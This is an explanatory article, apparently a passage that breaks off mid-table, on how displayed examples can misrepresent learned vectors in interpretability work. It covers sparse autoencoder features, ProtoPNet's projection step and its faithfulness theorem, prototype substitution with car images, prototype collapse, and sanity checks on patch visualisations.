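# Examples shown in place of learned vectors: when they mislead and how to check them

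## What it means to show an example in place of a vector

A neural network turns an image or a text into lists of numbers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous layer's list, and the last layer gives an answer, such as a bird species or the next word. The lists in between are the network's internal representations. They contain all the information available to later layers, but a person can't tell what they mean by reading several hundred decimals. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, therefore often show something readable in place of a list, such as a patch of a photograph or a few sentences from a corpus.

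An exemplar is a stored input, or part of one, shown in place of a vector to explain it. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes exemplars as intuitive and accessible, since they give a viewer something concrete where other methods give scores or masks. But an exemplar contains much more than the vector does. A photograph of a sparrow's head also has a background, a colour cast and a camera angle, and the viewer can't tell from the picture which of these the vector represents.

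### Vectors and three ways to compare them

A vector is a list of numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and five hundred fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but where the same arithmetic holds. The arrow from zero to that point has a length and a direction, and researchers often say "direction" when they mean the vector. Three ways of comparing two vectors matter here:

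- The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.
- Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths. It depends on direction alone: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle.
- Distance is the straight-line gap between the two points.

The dot product and the cosine can rank inputs differently. The dot product equals the cosine times the lengths of the two vectors, so an input can have a high dot product because its vector points in nearly the same direction as the learned vector or because its vector is long.

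A neuron is one unit of a layer. It typically takes the dot product of the incoming representation with its own weight vector, adds a constant, and applies a simple function that often turns negative results into zero. The output is called the neuron's activation, a term also used for any number that measures how strongly an input matches a vector.

### Where the vectors come from

Some networks have comparison vectors built into their design. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier trained to distinguish 200 species of birds. Its first layers turn a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each location. Each list is called a latent patch. The network also learns ten prototypes for every species, each a vector of the same size as a latent patch. To classify a bird, it computes the squared distance d²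 between each prototype and each of the 49 latent patches. It converts each squared distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the highest score for each prototype. A weighted sum of those scores determines the species. On one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447.

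Most networks have no prototypes, and in those the obvious thing to inspect is the neuron. Neurons are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated properties. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with a small example. A layer of two neurons can store two properties, one on each neuron. If the stored directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties, although no information is lost and the two directions are still at right angles. A layer may also store more properties than it has neurons, and then some of the directions have to overlap.

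A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller model that researchers train to look for directions in place of neurons. It takes a representation h from one layer of the network and computes

z = σ(Uh + b), then ĥ = Dz + c.

Each row of U is an encoder vector. Its dot product with h, plus a constant from b, gives the raw activation of one unit, and the function σ sets most of these activations to zero. Each column of D is a decoder vector. The SAE multiplies each decoder vector by its unit's activation, then adds the results and the constant c to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training brings ĥ close to h, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps few units active at a time. From here on, "feature" means one of these units.

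Shi and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million features for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 12 million of those features were ever active. The SAE's makers chose its total number of features, so that total doesn't measure how many features the model represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns against treating an SAE as if it revealed a unique set of features.

Each SAE feature has two vectors, an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which can point in different directions. The encoder vector has to separate the feature's own property from everything else in the representation, so it may contain components that only cancel out other properties. For this reason, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that the decoder vector is the more natural one to read as the feature. This complicates every display of SAE examples, because examples are chosen by their activations,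 which come from the encoder vector, while turning the feature up inside the model means adding the decoder vector.

In the SAE literature, "dictionary" means the set of decoder vectors, but a "neuron dictionary" is a browsable collection that pairs each neuron or feature with stored examples and usually a label. The label is a short description in words, which a language model has often written from those same examples. The largest public neuron dictionary is probably Neuronpedia. Its *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons from 10 models, and the site offers a search over 50 million features and other vectors. Its makers, Lin and Bloom (2024), wrote in *Announcing Neuronpedia* that "maximum activating examples can be misleading", and gave this as the reason for letting users run a feature on their own text.

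### Replacement and illustration

A bird patch on a ProtoPNet screen and a sentence on a Neuronpedia page relate quite differently to the vectors they stand in for, even though they look like the same sort of explanation.

In replacement, the example's representation takes the place of the learned vector. During training, Chen and colleagues overwrite each prototype with the nearest latent patch from training images of the same species, a step called projection. The network then compares new bird images with values computed from an actual photograph, and the display shows where those values came from. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) notes that projection moves the vector, which may reduce accuracy.

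Illustrating a vector with examples leaves the vector and the rest of the network unchanged, so the network loses no accuracy. Someone runs a corpus through the network, sorts the inputs by activation and displays the top few, called the max-activating examples. But these examples play no part in the network's computation, and Chen and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind are therefore not always faithful to its decisions.

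Prototype networks differ in whether the examples they show replace what was learned or only illustrate it. PIP-Net is a prototype network, but it has no explicit prototype vectors and so nothing to project, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Each of its prototypes is a channel, one of the numbers that the network computes at every location in the image. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), each prototype is displayed as the ten training patches that activate its channel most. These patches illustrate the channel, though a viewer who sees only the patches could easily think they replace it.

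Examples can mislead whether they replace a learned vector or only illustrate it. Projection makes a prototype identical to a latent patch, but not to the pixels on the screen, and still less to what a viewer thinks those pixels have in common with a new photograph. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that being able to display a reference does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Of the 101 papers they examined in detail, 26 offered explanations by example, and four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

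### A toy case

Representations with only three numbers are enough to show most of what can go wrong. Suppose a language model represented every text by how much legal content it has, how formal its tone is, and how many place names it contains. (Real representations have hundreds or thousands of unnamed entries.) Take the vector v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1. A text's activation is the unnormalized dot product of its representation with v, so it increases with legal content, somewhat less with formal tone, and not at all with place names.

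Text A might be a treaty article with a long list of countries, B a chatty message about a lawsuit, C a formal letter of condolence, and D a list of railway stations.

| Text | Legal, formal, places | Activation (dot product with v) | Cosine with v | Distance from v | Activation if A, scaled to length 1, replaces v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5, 10) | 7.0 | 0.57 | 11.7 | 12.25 |
| B | (6, 0, 1) | 4.8 | 0.79 | 5.3 | 3.27 |
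| C | (0, 6, 0) | 3.6 | 0.60 | 5.5 | 2.45 |
| D | (0, 0, 9) | 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 7.35 |

A has the highest activation, so a display with room for one example would show A. A viewer might then reasonably describe the vector as "legal text about countries". But place names, the largest component of A, have no weight in v, and C activates v about half as strongly as A despite having no legal content. A ranks first by activation because its vector is long. It ranks third by cosine and is the farthest of the four from v by distance.

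So far A has only illustrated v, so the error affects only the viewer's understanding. If we replace v itself with A, scaled to length 1, the score of the station list D rises from 0 to 7.35, overtaking both B and C. The viewer's description is now more accurate because the vector has changed to fit the example.

Projection in a ProtoPNet would not cause quite this error, because it picks the nearest candidate rather than the one with the highest dot product. Here the nearest text is B. Replacing v with B, scaled to length 1, still causes errors, but smaller ones. D rises from 0 to about 1.5, and C drops from 3.6 to 0 because B has no formal tone.

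### Five questions to put to a display

Each of these failures has its own remedy, and a display that passes one check can fail the next.

1. *Is the example's representation close to the vector?* A's cosine of 0.57 should make anyone hesitate, and the activation of 7.0 hides it. For a projected prototype the match is exact once projection is over. What one wants to know there is how far the vector moved, and whether the network's answers moved with it.

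2. *Does the displayed part cause the activation?* The place names in A take up most of the text and contribute nothing to the 7.0. Images add a further problem. Le and colleagues point out that a latent patch in a deep network draws on a large area of the picture, so a prototype may depend on pixels outside the box that the viewer sees. Cropping the photograph neatly around a bird's head does not show that the head produced the score.

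3. *Do the examples cover the full range of activation?* The top of the list can be unlike the rest of it. B and C both activate v, at 4.8 and 3.6, and neither contains more than a trace of the place names that dominate A. Someone who had seen all three would probably have dropped the countries from the description.

4. *Do similar inputs also activate it?* This runs the other way, from the example to inputs that resemble it. D shares A's most conspicuous property and scores 0. Trained SAEs have gaps of this sort even when every displayed example is correct. Shi and colleagues recount a case from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, in which one feature responds to words beginning with S but stays at zero on the word "short", where a feature specific to that word is active instead. The list of top examples gives no hint of the gap, since a list of active inputs cannot contain an input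 on which the feature was silent.

5. *Does the vector affect the output as the example suggests?* Nothing in the table says what later layers do with v. They might use it to predict legal vocabulary, or to choose longer words, or hardly at all. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, which start with the claim that information is present in the representation at all. The claim that a feature drives behaviour sits on the fifth, and it requires an intervention: someone changes the activation inside the network and measures what happens to the output. They cite work by Gurnee and colleagues on neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the prediction error of a model with 70 million parameters by 8%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the figure was 0.2%. A page of French sentences would have looked equally convincing for either neuron.

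## Replacing a prototype with its nearest training patch

Unlike most models explained with exemplars, ProtoPNet classifies new photographs with the same vector that the displayed photograph produced. This is due to a single training step, projection, which replaces each prototype with the vector of its nearest training patch. How useful this is depends on what projection changes and on whether a patch of something else would have worked as well.

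### From distances to points

ProtoPNet's similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), falls as the distance d between a prototype and a latent patch grows, and it falls fastest near zero. *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025), a later network, uses the same formula with ε = 0.0001. At that value, an exact match scores 9.21, a distance of 0.1 scores 4.6, and a distance of 1 scores 0.69. Moving a prototype 0.1 further from a patch lowers the score by 1.35 if they were 0.1 apart, but by only 0.09 if they were 1 apart. Projection moves prototypes, so it can change the scores of their closest matches the most.

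Max-pooling keeps only each prototype's highest score, so a head prototype can score well wherever the head is in the picture. The last layer then takes a weighted sum of all 2,000 scores to get one total, or logit, per species. Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. That species' head prototype scores 6.499, which is multiplied by its weight of 1.180 to give 7.669 points. The wing prototype adds 4.950. The species totals 32.736 points, against 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

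### Three stages of training

In the first stage, the convolutional layers (the ones that produce the latent patches) and the prototypes learn together. The last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other species. The training objective adds two distance terms to the usual classification error:

- The cluster cost takes, for each training image, the smallest squared distance between any of its latent patches and any prototype of its own species, and averages this over the images. Training makes it small.
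- The separation cost does the same with the prototypes of all other species and reverses the sign, so training pushes those prototypes away.

At the end of this stage the prototypes are free vectors, and no photograph corresponds to them exactly. The second stage is projection, which for a prototype p_j means

p_j ← the z in Z_j with the smallest ‖z − p_j‖,

where Z_j contains every latent patch of every training image of the prototype's species. A species with 30 training photographs offers 30 × 49 = 1,470 candidates.

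The third stage retunes only the last layer's weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero. Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is not species A, so it may be species B".

The third stage does not change the convolutional layers or the prototypes, so each prototype stays identical to a latent patch. If the first stage resumes, the prototypes stop matching the patches until the next projection. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which applies the method to brain recordings, notes that the original ProtoPNet projected its prototypes only at epochs 10, 20 and 30 and that they moved freely in between. A display made from a checkpoint between two projections would show patches that the network does not use.

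### Why not draw the prototype?

An earlier prototype network, by Li, Liu, Chen and Rudin (2018), had no projection. Its prototypes represented whole images, and a decoder, a network that turns a vector back into a picture, was used to display them. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when the training data were natural photographs. With any decoder, a viewer also can't tell whether the prototype or the decoder caused a blurred picture.

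Projection removes the need to generate an image of the prototype. Every prototype is the latent patch of some training image, which, in Chen and colleagues' words, "naturally and faithfully becomes the prototype's visualization". This is their case for faithfulness by construction, and it is right for the vector itself. *ProtoEEGNet* adds that projection also keeps a prototype from drifting into a region of the latent space without training data.

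The construction settles where the vector came from, though not what the pixels on the screen tell a viewer about it.

### What Theorem 2.1 guarantees

Chen and colleagues give a condition under which projection leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. Take an image that the network classified correctly before projection. For each prototype, let b be its old value, a its new value, and z the latent patch of this image that was nearest to b. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes the following:

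1. z is still the image's nearest patch after the prototype has moved to a.
2. For some δ between 0 and 1, no prototype moves far. A prototype of the correct species moves at most (√(1+δ) − 1) times the distance from b to z, and that distance is at most √(1−δ). A prototype of another species moves at most θ times the distance from b to z, minus √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
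3. Every species has the same number of prototypes, m′.
4. The last layer's weights are 1 between a prototype and its own species and 0 otherwise.

Then the logit of the correct species falls by at most Δ = m′ · log((1+δ)(2−δ)), and no other logit rises by more than Δ. If the top two logits were at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

For ten prototypes per species and δ = 0.1, a prototype may move at most about 4.9% of its distance to the image's nearest patch. Δ is then 7.37, so the guarantee covers only images whose top two logits differ by at least 2Δ, or about 14.7. The woodpecker's gap of 15.85 between the two species shown would be just large enough, but its weights of 1.180 and 1.127 break the fourth assumption. The weights at the first projection also break it, because they are still −0.5 for all 1,990 prototypes of the other species.

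Moving the prototypes less hardly lowers the required margin. As δ approaches zero, (1+δ)(2−δ) approaches 2, so Δ never drops below 10 · log 2, or 6.93 per logit. Taken literally, the theorem requires a gap of nearly 14 to guarantee that a prediction won't change, even when the prototypes have barely moved.

That floor comes from a loose bound, and the same assumptions support a much better one. A score can fall only if the prototype has moved away from z. Write d for the old distance and d′ for the new, larger one. The fall is then

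log((d² + 1)/(d′² + 1)) + log((d′² + ε)/(d² + ε)).

The first term is negative, and the second is at most log(1+δ). Replacing ten prototypes therefore lowers the correct species' score by at most 10 · log(1+δ), which is 0.95 for δ = 0.1. A similar calculation shows that any other species' score rises by at most −20 · log(1−θ), or 1.00. A margin of about 2 is therefore enough, whereas the published bound requires 14.7.

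| δ | Largest move, correct species | Largest move, other species | Margin by the published bound | Margin by the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 14.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 18.4% | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 37.8% | 4.7% | 14.7 | 7.4 |

(Moves are percentages of the distance from b to z, before the small deduction of √ε for other species.)

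So the margin is easier to meet than it looks. The limits on movement are harder to meet, since all 2,000 prototypes have to satisfy them for the same image. For the correct species, the second assumption also involves a tradeoff, because a larger δ lets a prototype move by a larger share of the distance but requires that distance to be shorter. As a result, no choice of δ lets a prototype of the correct species move more than about 0.17.

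A low cluster cost doesn't guarantee small moves, although Chen and colleagues expect them because training minimises that cost. The cost is low when every *image* has some patch near at least one prototype of its species, but small moves require every *prototype* to have a patch nearby. If one of the ten prototypes is the closest for every image of its species, the cluster cost can be close to zero while the other nine are far from any patch.

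Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem is only about predictions. It depends on distances and weights, and does not require that a come from a bird.

### Bird classifiers with prototypes from cars

The projection formula works with any set of images. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* defines it over a "projection dataset", which is usually drawn from the training images. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) used a set that contained no birds.

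They used ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches called tokens. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four tokens. Its score is the sum of their cosine similarities with the matching tokens of the new image, so the maximum is 4. Like ProtoPNet, it has a projection stage followed by retuning of the last layer. The task was the same 200 bird species, and the prototypes came from three sources:

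- the ordinary training photographs;
- 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 species outside the 200;
- Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs.

They tried two procedures with each of the two foreign sets. In the first, they used the foreign images for projection during training. ProtoViT takes each prototype from images of its own class, and a car doesn't belong to any bird species, so they assigned the foreign images to species at random. In the second, they trained an ordinary bird classifier for 30 epochs, replaced each finished prototype with the closest match from anywhere in the foreign set, and fine-tuned for ten more epochs. They ran everything five times, and the table gives the mean accuracy on bird photographs, in percent.

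| Backbone | Ordinary birds | Other birds, in training | Other birds, substituted | Cars, in training | Cars, substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 85.7 |

On average, accuracy falls by 12.5 points with cars in training, but by only 3.6 with closest-match substitution. With substitution, the CaiT model reaches 85.7%, about level with the 85.8% that the ProtoViT paper reports for it with bird prototypes. It also does as well with car patches as with patches of other birds (85.6%), though the car collection is much larger and so offers more possible matches.

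The resulting displays look strange but not obviously broken. A bird's eye matches a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4, and the model correctly classifies the bird as a Least Auklet. Black wings match black car doors, and an orange patch of plumage matches orange paint. Baniecki and Biecek warn against trusting their own interpretations of these matches, since a person who looks for a resemblance between two small crops will usually find one.

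These car prototypes all meet the conditions of the argument for faithfulness by construction, because each was copied from a real image and the classifier computes with it. So neither the copying nor high accuracy afterwards is evidence that a prototype represents what its picture shows. Someone who saw only an ordinary bird display would have had the same two assurances.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless. Baniecki and Biecek searched for the car patches whose vectors were closest to prototypes already learned from birds. If a vector stands for "small, round, dark and shiny", a headlight may match it well, and the bird display would have been wrong only in suggesting something as specific as an eye. The poor results with cars in training are also hard to interpret. In that condition, each prototype could be matched only to patches from the cars randomly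 assigned to its species, while in the other it could be matched to patches from any of the cars. The gap between 74.5% and 85.7% therefore combines the effect of a larger pool of cars with the effect of substituting later and fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning the last layer has its own effect on accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek also plotted accuracy against the share of prototypes replaced, before and after retuning the last layer, and accuracy fell as the share grew. They conclude that one has to separate the effect of the similarities from that of the last layer's weights. With 2,000 scores as input, the layer has many weights that can be adjusted to compensate for poor scores. The car experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be with 2,000 arbitrary vectors.

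### Leaving projection out

If projection neither gives the picture its meaning nor helps the classifier, one might simply drop it. Several groups have.

One reason to skip projection is that the nearest training patch may contain a confound, an irrelevant cue that happens to go with a class in the training images. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) reported that on tasks with confounds, projection tended to pull prototypes closer to these cues, and the network came to rely on them more. Its experiments therefore omitted the step.

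Peng and colleagues, who were concerned with accuracy, trained ProtoPNet and their own ProtoSolo without projection and measured how far each prototype was from the training feature that projection would have moved it to. Each ProtoSolo prototype is a 7 by 7 map of a single channel, whereas a ProtoPNet prototype holds the values of all channels at a single location. Unlike ProtoPNet, ProtoSolo also counts only the best-scoring prototype of each class towards the answer.

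| Network and data | Cosine with nearest feature | Distance to nearest feature | Accuracy with projection | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.93 | 1.36 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.95 | 1.16 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| ProtoSolo, birds | 0.99 | 0.01 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| ProtoSolo, cars | 0.99 | 0.01 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the prototypes stay closely tied to image features without projection, so the nearest feature can still be shown in place of the prototype. This is convincing for ProtoSolo, because projecting a prototype that is 0.01 away from its nearest feature barely moves it and hardly changes the accuracy.

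This is much less true of ProtoPNet. The cosine of 0.93 looks high, but the latent patches in Chen and colleagues' design contain only numbers between 0 and 1, and two lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine whatever they represent. The Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is 0.75 on birds. The distance of 1.36 is about eight times the largest move that Theorem 2.1 can allow for a prototype of the correct species. It also exceeds the theorem's other limit for that species, which requires the patch and the old prototype to be less than 1 apart. The theorem would therefore not apply to a typical prototype in this network on any training image of its species.

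Yet the reported loss on birds is only 0.6 points. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so predictions can stay the same when it isn't met, particularly once the last layer has adjusted. The 0.6 is also a doubtful measure of the loss from projection. Peng and colleagues use a ResNet50 backbone, but their figure for ProtoPNet with projection, 79.2 ± 0.1, is identical to the one Chen and colleagues published for the smaller ResNet34. If they copied it, the two columns come from different networks. The ProtoSolo rows don't have this problem, and there the loss from projection is 0.1 and 0.4 points.

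Without projection, 70% of ProtoSolo's prototypes had more than half of their displayed box on the bird, compared with 61% with projection. This is some evidence against the concern that unprojected prototypes drift into the background, though a box on the bird can still suggest the wrong property.

PIP-Net's prototypes are channels, so it has nothing to project. At each location of the image, a softmax turns the channels' values into shares that add up to 1, and max-pooling then keeps each channel's highest share. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these shares, with no negative weights. Instead of projection, PIP-Net has a pretraining stage with two objectives. The first rewards the network when the same channels respond at corresponding places in two altered versions of an image. The second rewards it for using every channel somewhere in each batch, since otherwise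 a single channel that always responds could satisfy the first objective.

Baniecki and Biecek note that PIP-Net is safe from their substitution because it has no projection stage. But without projection, its prototypes are not replaced with the vectors of training patches, so we need other evidence that the patches displayed represent the prototypes.

### Several prototypes, one region

The ten prototypes for each species are meant to cover different parts or aspects of the bird, but often several of them match the same region, a failure known as prototype collapse. Projection doesn't prevent this because it treats each prototype separately, so two nearly equal prototypes of one species can be replaced by the same latent patch. The display then shows the same crop twice, and the species gets points for it twice.

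In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this to neural collapse, a tendency of classifiers late in training to give all examples of a class nearly the same internal representation. If all latent patches of a species converge towards one average vector, that average is the best place for each of the species' prototypes, and all ten end up there. This plausibly explains what pulls the prototypes together, but it is too strong as a description of a finished network. In the limit, a patch of sky and a patch of wing would have the same vector, and training stops well before that point.

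They prevent the collapse by requiring the prototypes of a class to stay at right angles to each other and keep length 1, so no two can coincide. On birds, removing this constraint lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 85.2%. It also lowered consistency, which measures how reliably a prototype finds the same annotated body part in different photographs, from 76.8 to 65.0. Prototypes at right angles can still respond to the same place in the picture, so Jia and colleagues add a separate penalty for prototypes whose heat maps overlap.

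Their display shows the training patch with the highest squared dot product with the prototype, so it can choose a patch because its vector is long, as it did with the treaty text in the toy case. Squaring also discards the sign, so a patch that points the opposite way from the prototype can score as high as one that points the same way.

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, measure collapse directly. For one image, they find the grid location where each prototype of the image's class peaks and compute

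1 − (number of different locations − 1)/(number of prototypes − 1).

The result is 0 if all prototypes peak in different places and 1 if they all peak in the same place. Five prototypes that peak in only two places between them score 0.75. OPAL's prototypes are directions at right angles to each other, fixed before training. The network learns to fit its representations to them in a single stage, with no projection. As in PIP-Net, the channels compete at every location.

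When Carretero and colleagues removed this competition but kept the fixed directions, average collapse over five image collections was between 72% and 94%, compared with 0.1% to 4.9% with competition. So vectors at right angles were not enough to spread the prototypes over the image. The higher figures come from a network with one of its parts removed, so they don't measure how common collapse is in an ordinary ProtoPNet.

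A low collapse score is also easy to overrate. Two neighbouring locations on the same head count as different, and so does a location in the background. With ten prototypes per class, Carretero and colleagues found that a few began to attend to the background. OPAL's consistency on birds is 50.5, far above the 28.3 they list for ProtoPNet, but it leaves a good deal of room for a prototype to wander between body parts. (Such scores depend heavily on the setup. Jia and colleagues report 56.0 for ProtoPNet on the same birds.)

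None of this would have shown up in the accuracy figures. When Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition and the max-pooling, accuracy on birds dropped only slightly, but consistency and stability under added noise became much worse.

### What to record at projection

Most of the uncertainty in these results comes from the lack of measurements that would have been easy to make at the time. Anyone who trains a prototype network with projection can save a copy of the network just before the projection step and record four things.

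- *The distance each prototype moved.* A raw distance means little across networks with different scales, so it should come with the distance from the old prototype to the nearest patches of held-out images, which is the comparison in Theorem 2.1. The full distribution is more useful than the average, because the cluster cost permits a few stragglers. The same log will show how many prototypes of a class landed on the same patch.
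- *Accuracy immediately before and after projection*, on the same test images and with nothing else changed. Chen and colleagues compare their finished networks with ordinary classifiers and find a loss of at most 3.5 points, but that figure combines the effects of projection, the prototype layer and the retuned weights.
- *Accuracy before the last layer is retuned*, and again afterwards. Suppose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% at projection and returns to 79% after retuning. Someone who saw only the first and last figures would conclude that the patches had replaced the prototypes almost perfectly, when in fact the last layer had learned to work with different ones. Retuning can also improve a network that never went through projection, so the saved copy needs the same retuning before the two are compared.
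- *The result with an unrelated projection set.* The unrelated images should go through the same matching and the same retuning as the real ones, and both sets should offer the same number of candidates. If car patches then do about as well as bird patches, the accuracy of the bird version is no reason to think that its prototypes represent parts of birds.

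## Checking what the prototype responds to in the displayed patch

Viewers see a projected prototype as a crop of a photograph. A separate procedure chooses which pixels to include, and it can choose ones that had little to do with the match. Even when the crop is well placed, viewers have to guess what the network compares in it, such as the colour or shape of a beak.

### From a 7 by 7 grid to a box

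ProtoPNet's display starts from the similarity map, the grid of 49 scores between one prototype and the latent patches of one photograph. Three steps turn it into a crop:

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph with cubic interpolation, which draws a smooth surface through the 49 scores.
2. Keep the pixels above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map.
3. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains all of them.

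A photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 50,176 pixels. Each grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture. The top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, which is the area of a square 50 pixels on a side, or of roughly two and a half cells.

The percentile fixes the number of pixels in advance. A prototype that scores 9 somewhere in the photograph gets 2,500 pixels, and so does one that never scores above 0.5. The rectangle can also be much larger than the area it is meant to mark. Suppose the top 5% falls into two spots of 35 by 35 pixels, one on the head and one on the tail, and the tail spot is 100 pixels across and 100 pixels down from the head spot. The rectangle then measures 135 by 135 pixels and covers 36% of the photograph.

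A more basic problem is that interpolation treats each grid cell as if it depended only on the 32 by 32 pixels in the same position. Every convolutional layer with a filter wider than one location combines neighbouring locations, so after many layers the receptive field of a latent patch, meaning the pixels that can affect its value, may cover the entire photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

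### Removing the pixels that should matter

If a crop shows what the prototype matched, blacking out those pixels should lower the similarity score. Xu-Darme and colleagues ranked the pixels of a photograph by estimated importance and blacked out the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 2%. Each time, they divided the new score by the original score at the same grid location. The average of these ratios is near 1 if the pixels were irrelevant and near 0 if the score depended on them.

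They compared the enlarged similarity map with two pixel rankings that use the network's weights. The first, SmoothGrad, measures how strongly the similarity score reacts to each pixel, averaged over noisy copies of the photograph. *This looks more like that* (2021) introduced the second, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). PRP passes the similarity score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs that contributed, until each pixel has a share. They used a random ranking as a control.

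They also tested ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and keeps only the best grid cell before enlarging the map. The table gives the average ratio first for the prototypes' own training photographs, then for matching patches in test photographs. All four networks use a ResNet50 backbone.

| Network and data | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
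| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the standard display is barely better than chance. ProtoPNet's display is clearly better than chance on birds, but its photographs were cropped to the bird beforehand, which makes the display more likely to land on the bird.

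A misplaced crop can make a sound network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its most important pixels lay on the bird. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its test patches counted as background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, which is a single prototype. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* credits the work that introduced PRP with showing that ProtoPNet's imprecise crops can also do the opposite and hide a network's reliance on an artefact such as a watermark.

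The ratios compare rankings fairly within one network, but poorly between networks. When pixels were blacked out in PRP's order, the average score of a ProtoPNet prototype fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the picture was gone, while the same drop in ProtoTree took about 7%. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on larger areas because all species share them. The similarity formulas may be just as important. Starting from an exact match, a distance of 0.1 halves ProtoPNet's score, as in the earlier example. ProtoTree's score, exp(−d²), changes little near an exact match and is halved only at a distance of 0.83. This would also explain why scores on the prototypes' own photographs, which match exactly after projection, fall sooner than scores on other photographs in ProtoPNet but later in ProtoTree.

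On this evidence, PRP is the better choice for a crop, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* uses it to display the prototypes of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. But a better ranking does not always produce a clearer picture. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, compared PRP with the usual box on ProtoPNet. For one prototype of the red-breasted merganser, the box showed the back of the head and PRP highlighted the beak. They found that PRP mostly picked out nearby edges. The network may well use edges, but the deletion test could also favour them unduly, since blacking out pixels along an edge destroys a contour and may create a new one.

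### Changing the pixels that should not matter

One can also leave the box alone and alter the rest of the image. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, did this with each test photograph of the 200 bird species. They took the prototype with the highest score and drew its box, using the 90th percentile. Then they used the network's gradient to search, in 40 steps, for small changes outside the box that would lower the score.

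They measured how far the box moved (1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes divided by their combined area), what share of its score the prototype lost, and how many more prototypes of other species now scored higher. They also trained each network with a remedy that has two parts:

- An extra training objective compares the similarity map of the full photograph with the map after everything outside the top 10% has been blacked out, and penalises the difference.
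- Random masking covers one to six rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs.

The table gives the results for the standard networks and for the best version of the remedy, which for TesNet is masking alone.

| Network | Box moved | Score lost | Rivals gained | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4, 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, remedy | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5, 74.0 |
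| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5, 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, remedy | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9, 78.0 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8, 76.0 |
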